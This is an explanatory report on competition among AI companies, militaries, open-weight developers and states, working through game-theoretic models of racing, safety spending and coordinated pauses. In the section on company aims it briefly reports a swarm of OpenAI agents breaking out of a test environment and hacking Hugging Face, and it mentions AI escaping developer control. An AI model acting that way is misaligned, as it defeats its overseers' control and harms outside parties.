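# Fragmented AI development: how rivalry among companies, militaries, open-weight developers and states affects safety

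## Who builds advanced AI, and where their aims conflict

Advanced artificial intelligence today mainly means large general-purpose models, which are neural networks that developers train on vast amounts of text, code and images. These models can write, program, analyse data and carry out long tasks with little supervision. Training one that matches the best takes data centres full of specialised chips. An organisation that trains models at or near the best current capability is called a frontier developer. No single authority directs AI development. Companies compete to sell models, armed forces want them for war and intelligence, some developers publish theirs for anyone to run, and governments treat the field as a source of national power. Fragmentation is the division of AI development among many organisations that decide separately and want different things.

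Researchers disagree about whether fragmentation makes AI less safe. Some argue that rivals skimp on testing because each fears the others will pull ahead. Others reply that independent developers find faults a monopolist would miss or hide, and that having many developers stops any one from gaining too much power. Judging between these arguments takes some knowledge of who the developers are, what each controls and which of their aims conflict.

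### Counting the developers

The number of advanced AI developers depends on the definition, and a narrow one gives five. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the industry research institute Epoch AI, covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's company, formerly xAI. By its median estimates, in December 2025 OpenAI used computing power equal to about 1.7 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide (DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million), and the list leaves out every Chinese developer.

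The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly statistical survey from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI), lists 95 "notable" models from 2025, hand-picked for technical advance, historical importance or citations. Industry produced 87 of them alone and five with universities, while academia produced one alone. OpenAI released 19, Google 12, Alibaba 11, Anthropic seven, xAI five and DeepSeek four. By country, the United States had 50, China 30, South Korea five, and France, Canada and Britain one each. A model with authors in two countries counts for both.

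Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. By December 2025, twelve companies had published the safety policies that the commitments call for.

The number of models that count as advanced will depend even more on the chosen threshold in the future. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties above that threshold. The paper's median forecast is that only 14 to 16 models a year will come within a factor of ten of the largest training run up to that point. If that is right, the number of powerful models will grow while the number near the front stays about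 the same each year.

*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) counted 72 active projects, across 37 countries, aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of domains. Nearly half were in the United States and five were in China. The largest had over 100 times the staff of the smallest, so the 72 are not comparable with Epoch's five or Stanford's 95. Few of them could afford to compete today. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that rising costs shut out almost everyone except Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, their AI company partners, and their Chinese equivalents. xAI is an exception, having relied mostly on its own data centres in Memphis.

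The supply of computing power is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, sometimes from direct competitors. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes a deal in which Anthropic rents all of xAI's first Memphis data centre and part of the second for up to $15 billion a year. A company that rents chips to a rival could cut off the rival's access to them, and it knows roughly how many the rival has. Both facts are relevant to whether competitors could ever verify one another's restraint.

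### What each group wants and controls

Companies want revenue, but first they need investment to pay for the next model. In September 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations above a trillion dollars, as Connor Martin noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said, however, that safety concerns would delay his company's sale. Companies control the trained models, employ most of the researchers and have direct access to customers, including about a billion OpenAI users. Their published policies address severe risks through tests, security measures and limits on deployment. These policies fail if a model helps a customer do grave harm, is stolen or escapes its developer's control. OpenAI lost control of its models in the summer of 2026, when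 a swarm of its AI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

Armed forces want systems that work under attack and that no supplier can restrict or withdraw. They control defence budgets, secret data and closed networks, but they seldom train frontier models. Fitzgerald and colleagues found military connections in only nine of the 72 projects they surveyed, mostly for basic research. They found no major strategic programme, though a survey of open sources would miss a secret one. For armed forces, a safety failure means a weapon that hits the wrong target or a system that an enemy can fool. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that commanders may rely too heavily on a machine's judgement in a crisis. A commander would also count it as a failure if the supplier's software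 refused an order mid-operation. The supplier might consider the same refusal a safeguard that worked, and armed forces and their suppliers already disagree about where such limits should lie.

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone can run and alter it and nobody can recall it. The developer loses almost all control over the model on release. Developers publish to win users from closed rivals, to free customers from dependence on a foreign supplier, or because they think research should be open. Unrestricted open weights were the second most common form of release among the notable models of 2025, after paid access through the developer's own servers. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the best open model six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capability. Many open-weight developers worry most about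 models that outsiders cannot examine and that a firm can change or cut off at will. There is some evidence to support this concern, since developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models, which, as Stanford HAI points out, limits outsiders' ability to check safety claims. Publishing weights only partly solves this problem, because a developer can still withhold the code and data.

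States want economic growth, military strength and freedom from foreign suppliers. Stanford HAI treats the last as part of "AI sovereignty", a state's capacity to make its own decisions about AI within its borders. Governments write the laws and license exports, and they are building computing capacity: Europe and Central Asia went from three state-backed AI supercomputers in 2018 to 44 in 2025, when North America had 41 and China 85. Governments spend far less than private investors. American public bodies put about $20.4 billion into AI contracts and grants between 2013 and 2024, while private investment in the United States reached $285.9 billion in 2025 alone. The 2020 survey found no large government project to build AGI. Four years later a US congressional commission recommended one on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and in November 2025 an executive order launched the Genesis Mission,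 a national programme under the Department of Energy to speed up science with AI. States also count losing access to chips during a dispute, or a rival gaining a decisive military lead, as safety failures, and they may accept a higher risk of accidents to avoid them.

The four groups overlap. OpenAI sells ChatGPT to the public and builds data centres through partnerships with the United Arab Emirates, Britain, India and other countries. In the summer of 2025 it also published two open-weight models and took a contract from the US Department of Defense. The Emirates' Falcon models are both a national project and an open-weight release. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories of the Seoul commitments that had published no safety framework. They include Falcon's maker, the Technology Innovation Institute, as well as Mistral, MiniMax and Zhipu, which also publish weights. An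 organisation with several roles can have conflicting aims within itself. For example, a firm that publishes weights may promise a regulator that it will withdraw a dangerous model, which it cannot do once the weights are released.

### Aims that exclude each other

| One aim | Opposing aim | Why nobody can have both in full |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a model that proves dangerous (companies with closed models, regulators) | Release weights permanently (open-weight developers) | Copies on other people's machines stay there |
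| Limit what customers may do with a model (companies) | Use it for any lawful military purpose (armed forces) | Either the supplier or the commander has the last word |
| Reach the market before rivals (companies) | Test at length before release (regulators, safety researchers) | Each week of testing is a week in which a rival may launch |
| Keep weights and methods secret (companies, armed forces) | Let outsiders inspect them (open-weight developers, researchers) | Wider inspection means more chances of a leak |
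| Sell to customers everywhere (companies) | Deny the technology to rival states (states) | A sale abroad is also a transfer of capability |
| Lead all other nations (each state) | Hold to a common limit (states acting together) | A limit that binds everyone freezes or erases the lead |

Some of these conflicts leave room for compromise. Vetted auditors can inspect a model under a duty of confidence, which allows considerable scrutiny with little loss of secrecy, and a government can set a minimum testing period that delays every company by the same number of weeks. The conflict in the first row leaves much less room for compromise. A developer can delay the release of weights or release a weaker model, but it cannot withdraw weights once it has published them.

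### Number and distance

Fragmentation depends on how many developers there are and how much their aims differ, and the two can vary independently. Ten companies that sell coding assistants to the same customers have similar aims, and they could probably agree on what a faulty product looks like and on a common test for it. Two rival governments may fail to agree even on what they are trying to prevent.

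In 2020 the field was large, but its projects' stated aims were fairly similar. More than half the projects professed humanitarian goals, and 20 were multinational, including six that worked in both China and the United States. Fitzgerald and colleagues saw much potential for cooperation on safety, but warned that few companies admit to profit as a goal. Since then, high costs have reduced the number of developers at the frontier, while governments have entered with aims of their own. The frontier may therefore now have fewer developers, with aims that are further apart.

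Developers with similar aims can still conflict. If two developers both want to be first, only one can succeed. Their competition becomes a race when being first or ahead is worth so much that a developer gains by giving up safety for speed.

### Why sensible developers may still choose badly

Even a developer with no rivals can have a financial reason to skip safety tests, because some of the cost of an accident would fall on people who had no part in its decisions. Such a cost is called an externality. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model carries a 1% chance of an accident costing $100 billion, of which its developer would bear $5 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion for the world but only $50 million for the developer. Two more months of testing would remove the danger but cost the developer $200 million in lost sales. The developer skips the tests because they would cost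 it more than they would save it, even though the world as a whole would benefit from them.

Competition discourages safety testing by raising the cost of delay. Waiting two months might cost a monopolist only $30 million, because its customers have nowhere else to go, so it would run the tests out of self-interest. If rivals could take those customers in the meantime, the delay would cost $200 million, and a developer of the same character facing the same danger would skip the tests. A law that made the developer liable for a quarter of the damage would raise its own expected loss to $250 million, giving it a reason to test again.

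When each developer's best choice depends on what the others do, it helps to look for an equilibrium, a set of choices in which no developer gains by changing its own choice alone. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone in it. In a coordination problem, each developer would do better if all changed course together, but none gains by changing alone. Two simple games have this feature but need different solutions. In both, developers A and B each choose to be careful or to go fast. Each cell gives A's payoff and then B's, and higher is better.

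The prisoner's dilemma:

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A fast | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 3 for being careful and 4 for going fast. If B goes fast, A gets 1 for being careful and 2 for going fast. A therefore does better by going fast in either case. B faces the same choice, so both go fast and get 2, although each would get 3 if both were careful. Assuring A that B will be careful doesn't help, because A still gets more by going fast. Changing the payoffs can help. With a two-point penalty for going fast, A gets 3 for being careful and 2 for going fast if B is careful, and 1 and 0 if B goes fast, so being careful is better in both cases. The penalty can be a legal sanction, liability for damage or the loss of a contract. If the game repeats, it can also be the rival's refusal to hold back in the next round, but a race that ends with a winner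 may have no next round.

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts:

| | B careful | B fast |
|---|---|---|
| A careful | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A fast | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now A does best by matching B, since being careful gets A 4 rather than 3 if B is careful, and being fast gets it 2 rather than 1 if B is fast. The game has two equilibria, a good one where both are careful and a bad one where both are fast. Neither side needs the threat of a fine to stay in the good one, but each needs confidence that the other will be careful. With these numbers, A should be careful if it thinks the chance that B will be careful is above one half. If being careful alone would be a disaster, worth −3 instead of the 1 in the table, that threshold rises to five in six. Inspections, shared data on training runs, or a promise to hold back for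 as long as the rival does can provide the needed assurance.

After the heads of several American AI developers called for a slowdown, Martin wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that the companies see "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", in which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not take advantage. But a company that would really slow down once it had that assurance is in a stag hunt. Public statements cannot show which game the companies are in, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma also gains when its rival slows, and so has reason to call for restraint that it does not intend to practise. The share sales that Martin describes plausibly increase the reward for speed, which would make the situation more like a prisoner's dilemma.

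How far the aims of developers and governments conflict depends largely on what they expect to win. Rendall and colleagues discuss two beliefs about superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human: that the first state to build it could dominate the world, and that whoever builds it could lose control of it. Someone who holds only the first belief will prefer racing ahead alone to shared caution, as in the prisoner's dilemma, while someone who takes the second seriously may prefer shared caution, as in the stag hunt. Evidence about how hard such systems are to control can therefore change whether rivals prefer to race, even without a treaty or fines.

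The number of developers matters even in the stag hunt above, the friendlier game. With one rival, care was A's best choice only if A thought the rival was more than 50% likely to be careful too. If A has four rivals, as in Epoch's group of five, a single fast one may be enough to spoil the outcome. In that case, if the four decide independently, A must think each is at least about 84% likely to be careful before care is its best choice.

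## Formal models: does adding developers raise the risk?

In the stag hunt with four rivals, each rival's chance of being careful was an assumption. Real developers choose how careful to be, and the number of competitors can affect that choice. Economists and AI researchers study this effect with formal models, in which they specify the players, what each can do and what each wants, and then solve for the equilibrium. Such a model can show which assumptions lead to which conclusion, but it can't measure how dangerous AI is, because the researchers choose the numbers. Tracing conclusions back to assumptions is useful here because four models of much the same race give different results on whether more developers mean more danger.

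### When only the winner's precautions count

The oldest of the four models comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute that was published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. In the model, n teams race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The probability of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level, whatever precautions the losers took, so a winner that chose 0.7 brings a 30% risk.

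A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team succeeds, and 0 if any team causes a disaster, where e is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40% as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. Suppose that all n teams have chosen safety level s and one of them considers lowering its own by a small amount d. Its chance of winning rises by d/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the expected gain is d × s × e/μ. The cut also raises the risk of disaster by d if the team wins, which happens one time in n, so the expected loss is d/n. In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, which gives s = μ/(e × n), or full safety if that exceeds 1. With μ = 1 and e = 0.5, two teams take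 full precautions and the risk is zero. With three teams the risk is 33%, and with five it is 60%. The risk rises because each team in a larger race is less likely to win, and so less likely to cause a disaster through its own carelessness, while a given cut in safety improves its chance of winning by as much as before.

Enmity and the number of teams appear in this formula only as a product, so halving enmity has the same effect on safety as halving the number of teams. Bova and colleagues suggest lowering enmity with a "windfall clause", a pledge by every firm to give away part of any enormous profits from AI. If firms pledge half, and regard the donations as 20% as bad as a disaster, effective enmity falls by 44%. In the simplest case, that would improve safety as much as cutting the number of teams from nine to five.

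In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a newcomer therefore always raises the risk if everyone knows every team's capability. If nobody knows any team's capability, a newcomer raises the risk whenever e × n, counting the newcomer, exceeds μ. Otherwise, all teams take full precautions even with the newcomer.

The exception arises when each team knows only its own capability. A team of capability c then chooses a safety level of c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1, so stronger teams generally take more precautions. Adding teams has two opposite effects. Any given team becomes less careful. At an enmity of 0.5, for example, a team of capability 1.5 takes full precautions against one rival but only half precautions against four. But the winner is the strongest of a larger group, so it is less likely to be weak. With μ = 2 the first effect is larger, and the risk rises from 19% with two teams to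 44% with five. With μ = 5 it falls from 3.0% to 1.3%. The two risks are equal when μ is about 3.8, meaning that teams differ in capability by up to almost four times what any of them could gain by dropping all precautions. The risk at that point is only about 5%, so extra teams help mainly in races that were already fairly safe.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety, instead of choosing an abstract safety level. A firm that puts more into speed is more likely to reach AGI first, while safety work delays AGI but lowers the probability that it causes "doom", the paper's term for an existential catastrophe. The first firm to reach AGI wins a large prize, but doom harms every firm, including any that stayed out of the race.

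If the industry's total resources stay the same while more firms share them, the firms together spend more on speed and less on safety. AGI arrives sooner, and the probability of doom once it arrives is higher. This happens because a firm that speeds up improves its chance of winning at its rivals' expense, while a single owner of all the resources would have no rivals to gain from. The result depends on the assumption that new firms bring no resources of their own.

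The model also has a critical number of firms above which the expected value of reaching AGI turns from positive to negative for the firms, yet they still race. Suppose, with invented figures, that winning is worth 100 to a firm and doom means a loss of 100 for every firm. With two firms and a 20% risk of doom, each firm has a 40% chance of winning, worth 40, and an expected loss of 20 from doom, for a net expected gain of 20. With five firms and a 30% risk, each has a 14% chance of winning, worth 14, and an expected loss of 30, for a net expected loss of 16. But a firm that quits is still exposed to the risk from the other four. If that risk is 28%, quitting has an expected loss of 28, so the firm keeps racing.

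Dziuda gives this reasoning in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's policy school. According to the article, it helps explain why some AI executives warn of disaster while spending billions on development. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a similar argument in terms of investment options. The option to delay is valuable as a hedge against ruin, but the hedge is worth nothing if ruin is equally likely whoever moves first.

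Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it lowers the risk of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical number and raises it when there are more. The likely reason is that each firm weighs winning now against letting the race continue. With few firms, each expects to gain from the race, and extra resources bring that gain closer. A firm then has more to lose from causing a catastrophe, so it spends a larger share of its budget on safety. With many firms, they all expect the race to leave them worse off, and extra resources bring that loss closer. Waiting becomes less attractive, so each firm pushes harder to win the prize itself. At the critical number, the expected value of the race is zero, so bringing it closer doesn't change a firm's choice, and this is where the effect on risk reverses.

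A limit on computing power could therefore make an industry of two or three firms more dangerous but a crowded one safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that a cautious public developer can lower the risk by entering the race, because it favours safety over speed and its private competitors respond by being more careful.

### When the least careful player sets the risk for all

Polborn, the third author of the fixed-pool model, had earlier reached a very different conclusion about the effect of adding developers in a paper he wrote alone. In *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn 2025), N players each decide how loosely to restrict a technology. Looser restrictions make it more powerful, but beyond a level that nobody knows in advance, it causes a catastrophe for everyone. Whether this happens depends only on the player with the loosest restrictions. If the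 players survive, they compete for a prize, and the one with the most powerful technology has the best chance of winning.

A player who is stricter than the loosest rival gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer, so it loosens its restrictions too. All players end up equally loose, and the player who most values winning determines how loose that is. Whether they stop at a given level depends on this condition:

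α(N − 1)π / (N(N + π)) ≤ survival elasticity

Here N is the number of players. The prize is worth π to the most eager player, on a scale where a catastrophe counts as −1 and surviving without the prize counts as 0. The symbol α measures how decisive an advantage in power is. When α is close to 0, all players have nearly equal chances of winning, and when it is very large, the strongest is almost certain to win. The survival elasticity is the percentage by which the chance of survival falls when restrictions become 1% looser. If loosening restrictions by 1% lowers the chance of survival from 60% to 58.8%, a 2% drop, the elasticity is 2.

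The condition comes from comparing what the most eager player gains and loses by loosening its restrictions by 1%. Its chance of winning rises by α(N − 1)/N² percentage points, and winning is worth π. Its chance of survival falls by a percentage equal to the elasticity, and in a catastrophe it loses the 1 and its expected share of the prize, π/N. It holds back if the loss is at least as large as the gain, and dividing both sides by 1 + π/N gives the condition. The larger the left side, the more steeply the danger must rise before anyone stops.

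Polborn works through a case in which the risk rises linearly as restrictions loosen. The table applies his formulas to that case with α = 1. It shows the left side of the condition, then the probability of catastrophe.

| Players | Prize worth as much as the loss (π = 1) | Prize worth ten times the loss (π = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.167, risk 14% | 0.417, risk 29% |
| 5 | 0.133, risk 12% | 0.533, risk 35% |
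| 10 | 0.082, risk 8% | 0.450, risk 31% |

When π = 1, more players mean less risk. A player that loosens safety slightly will seldom beat nine rivals by doing so, while a catastrophe is about as bad for it however many others die too. When π = 10, most of what a player stands to lose is its share of the prize, which shrinks as others join, so each player has less to lose. Risk then peaks at four players and falls back to the two-player level only at twelve. Two is the riskiest number only when the prize is worth no more than the loss from catastrophe. If the two are worth the same, three players are as risky as two.

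Polborn considers this restriction mild because a player with π = 1 would accept a coin toss between winning everything and a catastrophe, and he thinks almost anyone would refuse. But π also depends on how bad it is to lose, because it compares both outcomes with surviving without the prize. In terms of Armstrong and colleagues' enmity, e, π equals e/(1 − e), so an enmity of 0.5 gives π = 1 and an enmity of 0.9 gives π = 9. Companies competing for customers may well have a π below 1. A government that expects the first state with superintelligence to dominate the world could have a π far above 1, and two is then no longer the worst number of players.

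The comparison also assumes that newcomers are no more eager than existing players. With five players at π = 1, the risk is 12%. Adding a sixth with π = 1 lowers it to 11%, but adding a sixth with π = 10 raises it to 34%, because the most eager player sets the level for everyone. If developers differ greatly, adding more of them raises the chance that one is very reckless.

The figures describe the best equilibrium, but complete recklessness by everyone is always an equilibrium too, since nobody gains by being strict alone. Like the economist Jack Hirshleifer, Polborn expects players to settle on the best one. Two players could probably do that more easily than ten, just as a stag hunt becomes harder with more hunters, which weakens the case that having more players is safer.

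### Launching early or waiting for a rival to try

The fourth model, in *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026), is about when two firms release their AI systems over two periods. Each firm has a new system that may be unsafe, and can either launch it in the first period or hold it back for beta testing, which gives imperfect information about its safety. An early launch shows the market whether the system is safe, and a firm can withdraw an unsafe one before the second period. An unsafe system does great harm to society, and the firm bears only part of it. A firm that launches early gains a larger market share than a rival that enters later. The two systems tend to be safe or unsafe together, because AI firms build on similar methods.

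Choi and colleagues compare what the competing firms do with what would maximise their joint profit. They assume that an early launch loses money by itself, so only the head start or the information gained could justify it. When beta testing is perfect, an early launch yields no further information, and the two firms would maximise their joint profit by waiting. Each may launch anyway to avoid coming second. The temptation grows with the size of the head start and the similarity of the systems. Similarity matters because it makes it more likely that both systems are safe, and a head start is most profitable when the rival's product also works.

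When testing is poor and the systems are alike, a firm's best available test of its own system is to watch the other firm launch. Suppose, again with invented figures, that launching early costs a firm 10 but yields information worth 8 to each of the two. The firms would together gain 16 for a cost of 10, but the one that launched would lose 2, so both wait. Choi and colleagues call this outcome insufficient entry.

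The outcome depends partly on how likely the technology is to be unsafe. As that probability rises, with the head start held constant, the firms go from launching too early to launching too little. When it is high enough, neither would launch in the first period, with or without competition. In this model, premature release is therefore a problem when the danger is moderate. In some cases the firms face a stag hunt, in which both waiting and both launching are equilibria, and if they launch, each does so only because it expects the other to.

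Insufficient entry hurts the firms but does not always hurt the public. Choi and colleagues find that when an unsafe system would cause great harm, society usually does best if neither firm launches in the first period, so the public may benefit when a rival makes a firm hesitate. Their conclusions also depend on being able to withdraw an unsafe system, which is impossible once its weights are published or an AI has escaped its developer's control. The model compares two competing firms with two firms acting as one, so it has little bearing on whether six developers would be worse than five.

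### What would settle the dispute

A fifth model shows that the effect of adding developers depends heavily on how their separate risks combine. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026), each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. A lab that arrives earlier is more likely to win a commercial prize, and a catastrophe at any lab wipes out all of them. In one version, each lab adds a hazard of its own. Beyond three labs, the pressure on each to hurry starts to ease, much as it does beyond four players in Polborn's model when π = 10. But total risk keeps rising from one lab to five in Gan's calculations, because every newcomer brings another source of danger. In Polborn's model, total risk can fall because it depends only on the least strict player, so a newcomer as strict as the rest adds no danger of its own.

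The better assumption for AI depends on whether different developers' systems fail for the same reasons. If five developers each carry a 5% risk and their failures are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 23%. If the only danger is a flaw they all share, the chance is 5%. Choi and colleagues cite evidence that most language systems now derive from a few underlying models and may inherit the same faults, which favours Polborn's assumption. Lapses in security or in containing test systems probably vary more between companies, so Gan's assumption is more realistic for those risks. Records of how often the same fault appears in rival models would help to decide between the two assumptions.

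Armstrong and colleagues assume that the losers' precautions make no difference, which is true only if the winner ends the race. But the best open-weight model is only months behind the best closed models in cyber capability. Unless the leader can use those months to protect everyone against less careful systems, the precautions of the developers behind it also matter.

Whether developers draw on a fixed pool of resources matters less to the dispute than it first appears to. In the main version of Gan's model, each new lab brings its own computing power instead of taking it from the others, and the total hazard does not depend on the number of labs as long as they all work at the same pace. Any change in risk must therefore come from the labs' incentives. Labs put 11% of their computing power into capability research when there are two of them, 50% when there are three, and 95%, the most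 the model allows, when there are four. The probability of catastrophe is 53% with two labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so only the direction of change is meaningful. That direction agrees with the result of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which suggests that adding firms can make them race harder even without a fixed pool.

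The pool does matter for predicting the effects of a chip limit or a subsidy. In any one year it is nearly fixed, because TSMC can make only so many chips, and a newcomer mostly gets chips that another buyer would have bought. Over several years, new developers may attract investment that would not otherwise have gone into AI. Data on where a new developer's chips, money and safety researchers came from would show which case is closer to the truth.

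How decisive a small lead is may matter as much as the number of developers. In Gan's baseline, a lab one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are tied. Making leads half as decisive cuts the risk with three labs from 75% to 49%, a slightly larger reduction than removing one lab would bring. Making leads twice as decisive raises the risk to 81%. In Polborn's model, the parameter α sets how decisive a lead is. With two players and a prize worth only a tenth of the loss from catastrophe, an α of 30 produces a 42% risk.

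Choi and colleagues list several reasons to think leads in AI last. Users' corrections and preferences help a developer improve its model, customers find it hard to leave an assistant that has learned their habits, and a lab with better AI can use it to build the next version faster. Nobody has yet reliably measured the combined effect. Gan assumed that three labs would put half their computing power into research, then set the decisiveness of a lead at the value that produced this result. Sales data could provide a first estimate by showing how many customers a developer loses when a rival's model overtakes its own and how many return when it regains the lead. The value of a military lead is much harder to observe, and governments may act on an overestimate.

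## Formal models: when would rivals stop together?

In most of these models, each developer decides only once how careful to be and cannot react to what its rivals do, but a joint pause depends on such reactions. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined in. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from that exchange and ask what would allow two such rivals to stop. The answer depends largely on monitoring, meaning whether and how soon each party can see that its rivals have slowed or stopped.

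### When each firm sees the other at once

In the model, two firms improve their technology at the same speed until they stop, and stopping is final. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. Development carries a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits for good. The risk depends only on the more advanced of the two technologies, so one firm stopping alone doesn't end it. Once both have stopped, the risk disappears and each keeps earning from the technology it has built.

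Suppose, with invented figures, that another month of development would raise all of a firm's future profits by 3% and carry a 2% chance of disaster. If its rival has already stopped, the firm continues until the monthly risk reaches 3%. The size of the gain depends on how far the rival has got. Fudenberg and Koh prove that development always ends between a floor, where a monopolist would stop, and a ceiling, where a firm level with its rival would stop if it believed the rival would stay at its current technology.

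Backward reasoning shows why neither firm goes past the ceiling. Once one firm stops there, the other faces a rival that will make no more progress, so going further isn't worth the risk and it stops too. While both are still developing, each therefore knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop immediately. If it carries on, the best it can hope for is that its rival stands still, and even then the risk outweighs the gain, so it stops. The argument extends to any number of firms, because each one that stops knows that the rest will see it and reason the same way.

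Stopping at the ceiling isn't necessarily safe. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, which uses purely illustrative numbers, the chance of disaster before the firms stop is about 44% at the floor and 78% at the ceiling. If the firms split the market evenly whatever they did, both would stop much earlier, at a risk of 22%. Perfect monitoring lets firms stop where it suits them, but their profits don't reflect the harm to everyone else.

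### When news of a stop arrives late

Fudenberg and Koh then assume that a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random lag. Until then, the firm that stopped loses profits to a rival that is still advancing, and the disaster can still happen. The rival can't tell whether the other firm is still racing or has stopped unnoticed. Beyond the ceiling, the firms are in what game theorists call a war of attrition, where both want the race to end but each would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped.

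If news is slow enough, stopping first costs a firm more than it gains, and endless racing becomes an equilibrium that ends in certain disaster. In a version with constant rates, this happens when

average lag ≥ (λ − α + β) / (r × α)

Here λ is the rate at which disaster strikes during a race, α is the growth in profit from a firm's own progress, β is the loss from its rival's progress, and r is the rate at which firms discount future profits. A more dangerous technology lengthens the lag that firms can tolerate, because it makes endless racing less attractive. The tolerable lag is shorter when racing is more profitable or firms are more impatient.

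Fudenberg and Koh's example has λ = 1, α = 0.5, β = 0.25 and r = 0.1, which gives a limit of 15. If these are yearly rates, even news that takes ten years on average to arrive would rule out endless racing, but the race could still end too late. At that level of danger, the chance of disaster after one firm stops and before its rival finds out is 50% if the lag averages a year, 8% if a month and 2% if a week.

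The war of attrition is also shorter when firms learn sooner that a rival has stopped. A firm that holds out gains only the lead it can build before its rival's stop becomes visible, while each extra month that both keep racing harms them both. Shortening the delay therefore reduces how far development is expected to run past the ceiling, roughly in proportion.

### When a rival might never stop

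A firm may also doubt that its rival would stop under any circumstances. Fudenberg and Koh add a probability that each firm is of a type that races forever, whatever it sees. The outcome then depends on trust, meaning how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is willing to stop:

- With low trust, both firms race forever in every equilibrium, and disaster is certain.
- With intermediate trust, stopping together at once and racing forever are both equilibria, as in a stag hunt.
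- With high trust, there is a limit on the probability that two willing firms race forever. If the odds that a rival is willing are twice the level where this region begins, that probability is at most 25%.

Faster detection can move firms from one region to another, sometimes to a worse one. The table uses the same example, again treating the rates as yearly, for firms that think there is about an 8% chance their rival is willing to stop.

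| Average lag before a stop becomes visible | Result |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 years | Stopping together is possible, and so is endless racing |
| Between 7 months and 2.3 years | Both race forever |
| Less than 7 months | Endless racing is no longer certain, and stopping together is possible again |

Firms can stop in two ways. The first is to agree on a date, but each firm is then tempted to race past it and stop only after seeing that the other has stopped. When news of a rival's actions travels slowly, waiting for it means a long period of danger, so firms willing to stop keep to the date. Somewhat faster news shortens that period enough that both firms wait, and neither stops. The second way is for one firm to stop first and hope that the other follows. Very fast news makes this worthwhile, because a willing rival will respond before much harm is done.

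Monitoring can't fully replace trust. In this example, firms never stop racing if each thinks its rival is less than about 5% likely to be willing to stop, even if monitoring is instant. These percentages are low because the example's danger is extreme, and a milder danger would require more trust.

The model also assumes that danger ends when development does. In an appendix, Fudenberg and Koh let the danger persist at whatever level the technology has reached. A firm then weighs the extra profit from continuing only against the increase in danger, so it has no reason to stop if the danger is high but no longer growing.

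### Slowing down without stopping for good

Real developers can pause and start again. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, allow for this and study pacing, or slowing the growth of frontier capabilities so that safety work and oversight can keep up. In their model, safety research advances at a fixed fraction g of the firms' top speed. Disaster is possible whenever the most capable AI is ahead of safety research, so a pause doesn't remove the risk until safety research has caught up.

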